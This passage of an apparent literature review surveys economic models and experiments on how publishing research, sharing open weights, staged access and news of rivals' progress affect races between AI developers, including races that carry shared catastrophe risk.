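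Gill (2008), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, examined a leader that publishes to make its rival quit. Publishing helps a rival that stays in the race, so a firm unsure of its own commitment would be reluctant to do it. A leader that publishes therefore signals that it intends to finish, and the rival may decide that it has little chance of winning. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, news of a leader's progress drove a follower out, while a transfer of knowledge could bring it back. In Gill's model, publishing both reveals progress and transfers knowledge, so the leader gains only if discouraging the rival outweighs helping it.

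The mechanism works without a patent, but only if the rival can be discouraged. A government-backed developer might continue even if it is unlikely to profit. AI developers can also show their strength without publishing their methods, because benchmark scores and a working product reveal how good a model is without revealing how to build it.

Academic scientists publish for credit. In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, Heesen (2017) asked when credit alone would make them share intermediate results. Suppose two equally fast scientists are working on a two-stage project, and one has just finished the first stage. If she publishes, she gets the credit for that stage, and both then have an equal chance of finishing the second stage first. If she keeps her result secret, she can work on the second stage while her rival is still on the first. But there is an even chance that he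 will finish the first stage before she finishes the second, and then he can publish it and take the credit.

If each stage earns 10 points of credit, publishing gives her 15 points on average and secrecy gives 12.5. If the first stage earns 1 point and the second 19, publishing gives 10.5 and secrecy 14.75. She should publish only if the first stage earns more than half as much as the second. Heesen proved more generally that scientists will share their work on projects with many stages if early stages earn at least as much credit, relative to their difficulty, as later ones. Commercial AI usually has the opposite pattern, because most of the income comes from the finished product. Individual researchers still gain reputation from papers, which may explain why a company that wants to hire them lets them publish results that have little effect on its products.

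Scientists could also agree to share everything. Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing*, showed that if sharing speeds up every team in the same proportion, each team's chance of being first stays the same and the discovery comes sooner. Every team then has a reason to sign the agreement. The argument fails if sharing helps some teams more than others, and a leading AI developer would have good reason to expect its followers to gain more than it would.

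### Who opens a model, and who keeps it closed

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models this choice for AI developers without using patents or academic credit. Each developer starts from a position that reflects its scientific progress, including the work it will do on its own. If it opens its model, it moves forward through outside contributions, which could be bug fixes, improvements or a better reputation that helps with hiring. Its rivals also move forward because they can use the model.

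A developer's payoff is its own position minus that of its best rival. It therefore opens its model when outside contributions add more to its own position than the release adds to its best rival's. Helping weaker rivals doesn't affect its payoff unless one of them becomes the best rival.

In a hypothetical example, developers A, B and C have scores of 100, 90 and 70 points. Each would gain 5 points from outside contributions. A's model would add 8 points to B's score, and B's model would add 6 to A's. C's model is weaker and would add only 1 point to A's score and 2 to B's.

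| Developer | Starting position | Outside contributions | Help to best rival | Payoff if everyone stays closed | Payoff if it alone opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 90 | 5 | 6 | −10 | −11 |
| C | 70 | 5 | 1 | −30 | −26 |

Only C opens. A and B still prefer to stay closed after that, so no developer wants to change its decision. Mladenovic and colleagues expect this pattern more generally, because the leaders already know most of what a weak developer can teach them, while the weak developer can still gain contributors and a better reputation. Their measure of social benefit is total scientific progress, which in this example would be highest if all three opened, but A and B stay closed because they care about their lead rather than the total.

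The same rule explains why a leader might publish what its closest rival already knows but withhold other work. If B had already worked out most of what A's model contains, A's release might help B by only 2 points. A would then gain more than B and would open its model, even if the release helped C by 12 points.

It also matters for laws that encourage openness. The European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain requirements. Suppose such an exemption is worth 2 points to any developer that opens its model. B would then open its model, because it would gain 7 points and give A only 6. A would stay closed, because opening would give B 8 points, more than A would gain. The exemption would let A use B's work while A's work stayed secret.

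Mladenovic and colleagues prove that when developers can release part of a model, there is always at least one equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would want to change alone. When developers must choose between fully open and fully closed, the paper gives conditions for an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that one exists. Small changes in the assumed gains can change the result, especially when a release would change which rival is best.

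Their model cannot show whether openness intensifies a race, because it holds each developer's own research fixed. When C releases its model, A does not respond by hiring more people or shortening its safety tests. The model also counts only relative position, so it treats a developer that earns a large profit in second place as a loser.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar prediction without any competing developer. In this paper, a developer offers a general-purpose AI model to a specialist company, which adapts it for a particular use. The developer earns a share of the income from that use if the model is closed, and a better reputation if it is open. A strong model can earn enough without much adaptation, so its developer usually keeps it closed. A weaker model needs the specialist's work, which partial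 openness makes cheaper.

In both models, developers with stronger systems are less open, so observing that pattern would not show which explanation is right. If Mladenovic and colleagues are right, a leader stays closed to hold back its nearest rival, and might open up if that rival fell far behind or already knew the same things. If the reason is income from customers, the leader would stay closed even if it had no rival.

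### Do free models shrink the prize?

Even a developer that learns nothing from an open-weight model may have to compete with it for customers. Suppose a customer values a company's closed model at $50 a month and a free model at $20. The company can charge about $30. If a better free model worth $35 comes out, the company can charge only $15. Anyone thinking of training a closed model from scratch can then expect half the income, so fewer companies should want to try.

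The effect on an existing company's next upgrade is smaller. Suppose the company could replace its current model, worth $50 a month, with one worth $60. While the free model is worth $20 or $35, the upgrade lets the company charge $10 more. If the free model improves to $55, the company can charge nothing for the old model and $5 for the new one, so the upgrade is worth $5. Once the free model reaches $60, the upgrade is worth nothing. In this calculation, a better free model never increases the income from an upgrade, and reduces it only if the free model is better than what the company already sells.

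This usefully corrects the idea that a company will always move faster when a free competitor catches up. But the calculation assumes a single seller of closed models and a fixed training cost. Companies can also learn from an open release how to train better models for less money, which makes an upgrade more attractive. For example, if the upgrade brings in half as much but costs a quarter as much to develop, a company may be more willing to go ahead with it. The effect on the race therefore depends on whether a release does more to take customers or to reduce research costs.

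The argument also assumes that developers are racing for revenue, which governments usually are not. A government that wants a military or political advantage has little reason to care that customers will pay less for a model. It may care more that a free model has brought its own researchers close to the frontier. If it had thought it was too far behind to compete, that progress could persuade it to start spending, just as the follower in Grossman and Shapiro's race returned after getting the leader's result. Open models could therefore reduce competition between companies and increase it between states. A government could also decide that free models meet its needs and spend less, but this is less likely if it worries that future models will not be open.

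### When a rule requires openness

If companies publish less than would be good for everyone, a government could require them to publish more. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) shows how such a rule could backfire through prices.

In their model, a developer sells access to an AI model to a company that builds an application on it. A second developer arrives later and offers an alternative at a low fee. The first developer chooses between a high and a low fee, and decides how much technical information and how many tools to publish. Openness makes its model cheaper to adapt, so the application company does more with it. But some of what the first developer publishes also makes it easier for the company to switch to the newcomer's model later. The company also gains experience that helps only with the first developer's model. It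 stays with the first developer if the benefit of that experience is at least as large as the help that openness gives the newcomer.

The first developer has three strategies. If experience matters little, it expects to lose the customer, so it charges the high fee and publishes everything (Xu and colleagues call this "Harvest"). If experience matters more, it keeps the high fee but publishes less to make switching harder ("Defend"). If experience matters a lot, it charges the low fee and publishes more ("Dominate"). The low fee encourages the customer to use the model heavily and build up experience, so the developer can publish more without losing the customer.

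The figures below follow from their formulas, with values that they use in an illustration.

| Strategy | Strength of experience | First-period fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | First-period adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 |
| Defend | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| Dominate | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 |
| Any of these, with full openness required | | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 |

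Under a rule that requires full openness, the first developer can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee. A developer that would have chosen Dominate raises its fee fivefold, though its model is only 6% more open. The customer then does 42% less adaptation in the first period and 4% more in the second, because the newcomer's model is easier to adapt. The total benefit to the developers, the application company and its users falls by about 3%.

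With these values, however, the rule reduces the total benefit only when the strength of experience is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the model covers. Without the rule, a developer that chooses Defend sharply restricts openness and already charges the high fee. In that case, with the strength of experience at 0.20, the rule raises the total benefit to more than two and a half times what it was. Xu and colleagues also find that the harm can disappear if the customer can carry some of its experience over to the newcomer's model. The harm depends on unusually strong ties between a customer and one developer's model, but the values are illustrative, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely it is in a real market.

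Xu and colleagues hold model capability fixed, so their analysis covers prices and use but not research. The profits they calculate still matter for the incentive to invest. At the values in the table, the rule costs the first developer nothing under Harvest, about 1% of its profit under Defend and 18% under Dominate. A requirement to publish would therefore discourage research most among developers that expect to keep their customers for a long time, and little among those that expect to lose them anyway.

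## Models of AI races with shared findings and shared danger

In the models discussed so far, a firm that loses the race loses only money. People who worry about AI races usually fear a worse outcome, in which a developer in a hurry builds a system it cannot control and everyone suffers, including its rivals. A shared hazard is a danger that one developer's research creates for all developers. It gives each of them a reason to slow down, and publication can strengthen or weaken that reason by changing how much a developer loses by waiting.

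### A leader with no time to wait

Bostrom expected openness about science and code to make it harder for a leading developer to wait without being overtaken. If developers share the same algorithms, more of them will be close to the frontier when the most powerful systems arrive, and the leader will have less time for safety work. Suppose making a system safe takes six months after it first works. A leader that is twelve months ahead can do this work and still be first, but one that is only four months ahead would be overtaken, perhaps by a less careful developer. It may not be possible to do the safety work earlier, because some controls may depend on the details of the finished system.

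Safety measures can also make a system less useful. A developer with a long lead could accept a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one while it looks for a better method, but a developer with close rivals might not risk the delay. Having more competitors makes it more likely that one will go ahead without safeguards, and makes it harder for all of them to agree to wait.

Bostrom also gave reasons why openness might make development safer. Outside experts need to study a system to make it safer or more capable, so openness speeds up both kinds of work, but safety may gain more. Developers can test a system's capabilities, but they can more easily fool themselves about its safety, so outside criticism is more valuable for safety work. Outsiders may also care less about profit. But safety researchers probably share much of their work already, in which case more openness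 would mostly speed up other work.

A commitment to share could also calm a race, because developers that expect to benefit from advanced AI even if a rival builds it first have less reason to put speed before safety. This resembles De Fraja's patent race, in which a firm helps its rival because losing is not so bad. But the commitment has to last until the end of the race. Research that developers publish long before the dangerous stage will have spread by then anyway, so a developer could publish freely now and become secretive later. Its rivals therefore have no reason to treat its early openness as a promise.

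Bostrom therefore judged each kind of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques seemed clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. Openness about goals and governance could build trust. News about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare, but might also intensify the race. Openness about science and code was the main concern, although it would also make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI to itself. Bostrom argued for the direction of each effect but did not estimate its size.

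### What happens if every finding is public at once

The danger in Bostrom's account comes from losing first place. If developers published everything immediately, nobody could hold first place. Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models what would follow.

In this model, N equally capable AI laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on research. A lab that reaches the final milestone earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Each lab also owns a business that keeps its value whoever wins. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the prize and every lab's business. In Gan's main scenario, slower research reduces the danger because safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability.

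Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe would occur. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe. If every lab took one month longer, the total hazard would fall by an amount v. Each of the N labs creates an equal share of the danger, so if only one lab took a month longer, the total would fall by v/N.

That lab also loses something by waiting. It receives its income a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate. Its chance of winning the prize falls too, which costs it k(N − 1)s/N, where k is how much the prize depends on arriving early and s is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. It accepts the delay only if

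v/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)s/N

or, multiplying both sides by N,

v ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)s

If a rule made all the labs wait together, their chances of winning would stay the same. Each would lose only r, and the hazard would fall by the full v, so they would gain from waiting whenever v ≥ r.

Complete and immediate publication leads to the same condition without such a rule. All labs work from the same findings, so a cutback in research that would otherwise delay one lab by a month delays all N labs by one Nth of a month. The hazard falls by v/N as before, but the lab that cuts back loses only r/N, because its income arrives one Nth of a month later and no rival gets ahead. It therefore accepts the delay if v ≥ r.

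Gan calculates this for a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The example uses three labs, with r at 0.25% a month, k at 7.5% a month and s at one half. The racing condition is then 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%.

| | Three labs with private research | Complete, immediate publication |
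|---|---|---|
| Hazard that a month's delay must remove | 8.3% | 0.25% |
| Share of computing power spent on research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of the takeoff | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 6% |

Gan offers these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios. Gan chose k so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The 8.3% therefore follows from assuming that labs race this fast, and is not evidence that they do.

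The result also depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, racing labs would delay by a month only if that removed at least 1.7% of hazard. This threshold is about seven times the one with publication, instead of 33 times. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. At 5%, a month's delay from the racing pace would remove only about 0.3%, barely above the 0.25% that labs would require even if they published everything, so they would have little reason to slow down.

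Publication slows these labs because it makes research less rewarding. Arrow worried about this effect, but these labs do more research than is good even for themselves, so a weaker incentive helps them.

Gan and Bostrom differ partly because Gan's labs all fear a catastrophe equally, whereas Bostrom worried about a developer that doesn't. Suppose one of the three labs ignores the danger and puts 95% of its computing power into research, the most that Gan's model allows. Because all three can use what it publishes, the other two can stop their own research without falling behind, but they can't make the careless lab stop. Even if they stop completely, the three labs still spend an average of 32% of their computing power on research, and by Gan's formula the takeoff lasts about 21 months, only three months longer than in the race.

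### Publication that stops halfway

Gan names three ways real releases fall short of complete publication: developers often publish after a delay, they keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Delaying publication gives a lab a head start. With k at 7.5%, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. By the same formula, a four-month lead gives it a chance of about 40%. Publishing sooner therefore removes much of the advantage, but labs still have some reason to hurry. Private research also gives them a reason to hurry, because a lab can get ahead by working faster on what it doesn't publish. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, which could use the shared findings without contributing any. The domestic labs would then have a rival to fear again.

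Partial publication can also bring in new competitors, and Gan finds that more labs make each one race harder.

| Labs | Hazard that a month's delay must remove | Share of computing power spent on research | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

When more labs compete, each has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the harm it might cause. Gan does not calculate what happens when labs publish only some of their findings, but the formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose partial publication makes an early arrival less valuable, which lowers k, and also lets a fourth lab join the race. The four labs will race harder than the original three unless k falls by a quarter, from 7.5% to about 5.6%. If two labs join, k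 has to fall by almost 40%. A release that helps newcomers but keeps the leaders' main advantages secret could therefore speed up a race that complete publication would slow down.

This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the total danger at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are. If each additional lab instead adds as much danger as each existing one, a fourth lab lowers the figure from 8.3% to 8.0%, so each lab becomes slightly more willing to wait. Even then, Gan finds that the overall chance of catastrophe rises with each lab added, up to five.

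The other assumption is that newcomers are as strong as everyone else. Publication usually helps weaker developers most, as in Cottier's estimates of how much public training code helped GPT-3's imitators. So withholding code mostly keeps out developers that were unlikely to win, and publishing it may increase rivalry less than a fourth lab of equal strength would.

The model also qualifies Bostrom's favourable view of publishing safety research. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the labs' original pace. But the racing labs would respond by raising the share of their computing power spent on research from 50% to 61%, and the chance would fall only to 66%. If sharing safety findings raised productivity this much, it would still make the race safer, but the labs would lose about a quarter of the benefit by going faster.

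### News about who is ahead

Some publications, such as benchmark scores, show rivals only how capable a developer is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) examined how such information affects safety. In their model, each team starts with some level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left always wins, and then either succeeds or causes a disaster that harms everyone.

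In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) treat this model as an extreme case of a more general one about two states. They use "enmity" for how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. With enmity of 0.9, a state values winning safely at 1, its rival winning safely at 0.1, and a disaster at 0.

If each state knows the other's capability, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.45 and enmity of 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. The follower values a safe win by the leader at 0.1, against 1 for its own, so letting the leader win is worth 0.05 to it (0.1 × 0.5). It would therefore cut its own safety as low as 0.05 to win. At those safety levels the two perform equally, so any extra caution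 by the leader would let the follower win.

If each state knows only its own capability, it has to guess whether it is ahead. A strong state thinks that it probably is, so it can afford more safety. In the extreme case its safety level is its capability divided by 1 plus enmity, again up to 1. These two formulas give very different effects of the same news:

| Capabilities of the two states | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both know |
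|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 37% | 100% |
| 1.2 and 0.3 | 37% | 0% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that states could on average be safer not knowing about each other. News of a distant rival lets the leader race less hard, but news of a close one makes both states abandon safety, and that harm can outweigh the benefit.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this result depends on the better performer always winning. They add luck to the model and use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly a performance lead affects the outcome. In their main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning. Below that level, luck matters more, and a state gains little by sacrificing safety. States that know they are evenly matched therefore become much more careful, while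 weak states that don't know how they compare with their rivals keep taking risks.

Publishing a method could itself make a race more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching among many ideas, and high when a technology builds on an existing one. Once a method is published, developers can follow a known procedure instead of searching for one, so the developer with more chips and staff can be more confident of winning. News that a rival is close may then do more harm than it would have before publication.

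They also consider states that don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell whether their resources will help them build the technology at all. They find this at least as safe as when each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. Before GPT-3, OpenAI's competitors were in something like this position, with the means to build a large language model but little idea of its value. Announcing that a new approach works could therefore make a race more dangerous, even if the announcement doesn't reveal who is ahead.

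Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the history of nuclear weapons and missiles. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. American scientists began to conceal their work as a bomb began to look more achievable. In 1957, the Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik led President Eisenhower to prioritise a delayed American satellite programme. Secrecy about missiles led to a race as well. The US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases match the model's predictions, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and the Cold War gave both governments many other reasons to hurry.

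Open weights let developers that lose the race still run powerful systems. When the loser's system can also cause a disaster, each state's caution protects everyone less, and both take more risks. The formula in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper implies that, with enmity of 0.9 and no knowledge of capabilities, safety can fall by 45% if the loser's choices matter as much as the winner's.

Hostility also affects whether a small gap is dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. In its model, a follower that is only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so publication that helps it catch up could lead it to use the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite work by Stafford and co-authors in which a larger gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter enemies.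 Sharing knowledge might therefore make a race between bitter enemies safer.

### Races in which rivals can respond

In the models of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its level of safety once. A side that learns its rival is close can't offer to slow down if the other does, because neither chooses again. AI developers make such choices repeatedly, which can reverse the effect of learning how close a rival is.

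In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in making AI safe, rises at a steady rate. If either firm's capability exceeds it, both face a risk of disaster that would end all their profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

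For example, suppose a firm's profits grow by 40% a year when it develops at full speed, but a rival developing at full speed reduces that growth by 20 percentage points. The safety threshold rises at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both firms race and 10% if both pace. If the risk of disaster from racing is less than 10% a year, the extra growth is worth more than the danger, and the firms can't keep to a slower pace. At higher risks, both would be better off pacing, but each may be tempted to race in secret.

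In Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden progress, each firm sees its rival's capability only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can build up a lead during that time. Once its rival finds out, both race. With a constant risk above the safety threshold and profits discounted at 30% a year, their formula gives these limits:

| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | Longest delay at which both firms can keep pacing |
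|---|---|
| 5% | None; they race even if they see each other's progress at once |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | About 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

Prompt news about a rival helps here because it lets firms respond quickly, and a firm that expects its rival to react within weeks has little to gain by racing ahead. In a one-off race, a firm can use the same news only to judge how hard it has to try. In Fudenberg and colleagues' patent race model, competition was also less intense when firms saw each other's progress sooner, but this was because the follower gave up.

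However, whatever the delay, each firm may still race simply because it expects the other to. Publishing capabilities can therefore make restraint possible but does not ensure it. The argument also would not apply to a breakthrough that settled the race at once, because knowing that a rival has moved ahead is useful only if a firm can still respond.

The model also suggests that a narrow gap need not intensify a race. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader may keep pace with the safety threshold, or pause if it has gone above it, and both firms slow down once they are level. Sharing knowledge with the follower could help them draw level sooner. If the danger is too small to make pacing worthwhile, however, two level firms race.

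### Sharing with some and not others

A leader that publishes its research gives knowledge to everyone and asks for nothing in return. It might do better to offer that knowledge to one rival in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models such a bargain on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons can receive help with civilian nuclear power.

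In one model, two states do research that brings immediate benefits and might at any point lead to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Each year of research can also cause an accident that harms both. The states can strike a bargain in which the follower stops its research and the leader, whenever it makes a discovery, hands over an older one. The follower keeps improving, but the gap stays the same. The leader can be sure of reaching the breakthrough first, the follower saves the cost of research, and accidents become less frequent because only one state is exploring new technology. If either breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

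When the immediate benefits of research are fairly large and the breakthrough matters a great deal, the bargain can work only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. In Stafford and Trager's example, both states keep to it if the follower is two discoveries behind. If the follower is only one behind, it would rather try to win. If it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears the follower enough to keep sharing. When the immediate benefits of research are small, a follower that is far enough behind stops racing on its own.

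Paying the follower money would not work as well, because the follower would become less of a threat as the leader moved further ahead, and the leader would eventually stop paying. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. The bargain can survive even if neither side can observe the other perfectly.

By the same reasoning, general publication is a poor substitute. A follower that can download the leader's results doesn't need to promise anything in return. Other developers can use the results too, and if someone breaks an agreement, the leader can't take them back and can only stop publishing new ones. A leader that had already published most of what it knew would therefore have little left to trade for restraint.

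A developer can also share with some people first and everyone else later. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a single lab whose new AI model can find software security flaws, which defenders can repair and attackers can exploit. Defenders need more time than attackers because they have to write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. Attackers keep their time advantage if the lab gives the model to neither side, or to both at once, since that speeds up both. If defenders get it first, they can repair some flaws before attackers have the same help.

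Landolt and colleagues applied their model to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave to selected partners. The best period of early access in the model was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per weekly round. That length is not a reliable guide for a real release, because a panel of AI personas estimated the capabilities used in the calculation, and the researchers chose the lab's cost of waiting from a range in which a limited period of early access would be best. The conclusion that some early access is best is more robust, since it held in at least 80% of their simulations for each new model they considered.

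This model is about the gap between defenders and attackers, so it doesn't show whether early access narrows or widens the one between AI developers. But competition between developers could determine whether early access is possible. Landolt and colleagues include only one lab and give it a fixed cost for each week of waiting. If a rival had a model of similar ability, the lab could lose customers by waiting, and the rival could end the defenders' advantage at any time by releasing its own model to everyone. If a rival four months behind published its weights as soon as it caught up, the defenders' advantage would last about 17 weeks instead of 24.

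## Experiments on disclosure and racing

In the models discussed so far, developers always follow their incentives when responding to rivals. Researchers can test whether people do the same by running contests in which they set the rules, such as who may see whose work and how much a player gains by being ahead.

### A contest with and without shared code

The experiment that most resembles publishing research is a programming contest that Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) describe in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. Contestants had two weeks to write a program for Harvard Medical School that identifies which gene segments make up a DNA sequence. Faster and more accurate programs scored higher. The contest drew 733 sign-ups from TopCoder, a platform that runs software contests. The researchers ranked the contestants by past performance, divided the ranking into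 consecutive sets of three, and randomly assigned one person from each set to each of three groups, so the groups were about equally skilled.

In one group, contestants couldn't see each other's programs until the contest ended. In another, they could read and copy each program as soon as it was submitted for scoring. The third group kept programs secret for the first week and shared them in the second. Contestants could see each other's scores even when the programs were secret, so the groups differed in their access to code, not in their knowledge of who was ahead.

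The secret group and the sharing group each competed for $1,000 a week. In the secret group, the five people with the best programs split all of it, and the winner got $500. In the sharing group, the top five split half of it, and the winner got $250. The other half went to people whose earlier code the top five said they had used.

| | Secret until the end | Secret, then shared in week two | Shared throughout |
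|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Times people opened others' programs | 0 | 654 | 1,359 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

People worked less when they had to share. Among those who submitted programs, the sharing group reported working an average of 10.0 hours and the secret group 14.1. About 40% didn't answer, but if they worked as long as the others, the sharing group put in about 330 hours in total and the secret group about 650. The sharing group also submitted 69% fewer programs, but this probably exaggerates the loss of effort, because people who can read others' programs need fewer trial runs of their own. It is less certain that sharing reduced participation. Boudreau and Lakhani call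 the drop significant, but by a standard test on the raw counts, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

Despite the lower effort, the best program in the sharing group scored 41% higher than the best in the secret group. Of the 33 people who submitted programs, 30 had studied other people's, opening an average of 34 each, mostly in the first week. Their scores then rose together, close to the best score so far, while scores in the secret group rose and fell independently.

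In AI-race terms, sharing roughly halved the intensity of the race between contestants and moved the frontier further. It narrowed the gap only near the top. The distance between the best score and the 90th percentile shrank from 24 points to 6, while the median contestant did no better than under secrecy. Some low scorers may have stopped early, but the pattern also fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity, since stronger programmers can do more with someone else's code.

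Sharing also made people's work more alike. Three experts classified each program by which of ten basic techniques it combined. The sharing group had fewer programs, so fewer combinations were to be expected, but its programs were also more concentrated, as if spread evenly over seven approaches instead of ten. All of them used approaches from the better half of those tried in the experiment, so sharing steered people away from poor ideas. Converging helped because the popular approaches happened to be good. On a problem where the best solution is an unexpected one, the same behaviour could leave everyone improving an inferior method.

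The experiment has two main weaknesses. First, it changed the prizes along with the disclosure rule, so people may have worked less because first place paid half as much rather than because rivals could copy them. Second, it tested each rule only once. Contestants who copy from each other are not independent, so one brilliant early program could have raised scores across the whole sharing group. The third group offers some reassurance, because it fell between the other two on participation, submissions, variety and best score. Boudreau and Lakhani expect the trade-off between effort and reuse to hold elsewhere, but not the higher quality.

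The third group also most closely resembles a developer that publishes after a delay. It had almost as many participants as the secret group and three quarters as many submissions, and its median score was the highest of the three. If other trials gave the same result, a delay would preserve most of the incentive to do research while still letting others build on it.

### Level rivals and distant ones

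Contestants in Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment knew the disclosure rule from the start, so those in the sharing group could expect rivals to copy any lead immediately. The step-by-step model predicts less effort when competitors expect such copying, but more effort after a single unexpected release lets a follower catch up with the leader. A laboratory experiment has tested part of the second prediction.

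*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which players paid for research that could move their technology up one step. The researchers increased competition by reducing what players earned when they were level. Level players then invested significantly more, and followers invested less. Both changes match the model. In the model with no copying, if level firms go from splitting the profit to competing it all away, each level firm's effort rises from 1.00 to 1.41 and a follower's falls from 0.73 to 0.59.

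A company that is behind has less reason to catch up if it expects that doing so will start a price war. So if AI developers with equally good models undercut each other's prices, publication that brings two of them level should make those two work harder, but companies still behind would have less to gain from catching up. The experiments didn't vary how easily a rival could copy the leader's advances, so they don't test whether lasting openness reduces effort.

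Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with no fixed end, several prizes and some luck. In theory, small changes in the set-up determine whether rivals keep competing or one takes a permanent lead and total research falls. In the experiment, players' strategies changed far less than the theory predicts, and in most versions of the game one player ended up with an entrenched lead. To explain the difference, the researchers extended the theory to players who make mistakes, but make costly ones less often.

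This is a reason to distrust the most extreme predictions of patent-race theory, such as that a follower will quit as soon as it is slightly behind. But in a 2008 version of the paper, Breitmoser and colleagues report that investment was highest when rivals were close, which supports the theory's broader prediction. If AI developers behave similarly, publication that narrows the gap between them should raise spending gradually, rather than suddenly at some critical distance. However, the gap in these races depended partly on how much the players had already invested, so some of the pattern may reflect the kind of people who stay close to their rivals, rather than an effect of closeness itself.

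### Choosing between speed and safety

Players in those experiments could go faster only by spending more. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead let players go faster by taking risks. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paid each £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. Each player acted as a technology company competing against one other. In every round, players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

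The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

People's choices varied little with the maximum, even though it greatly affects the expected payoff from taking risks. After the first round, they chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. If a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe, a player who also plays safe every time ties and earns 59 units. A player who always takes the risk can expect 109 units if the maximum is 10%, but only 12 if it is 90%. The small drop from 64% to 56% is also uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the versions months apart,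 and 69% of players in the 10% version came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Once they controlled for such differences, the drop was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers had announced two tests in advance, but found neither a difference between the 60% and 90% versions nor more risk-taking in the race among players who like gambling. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so.

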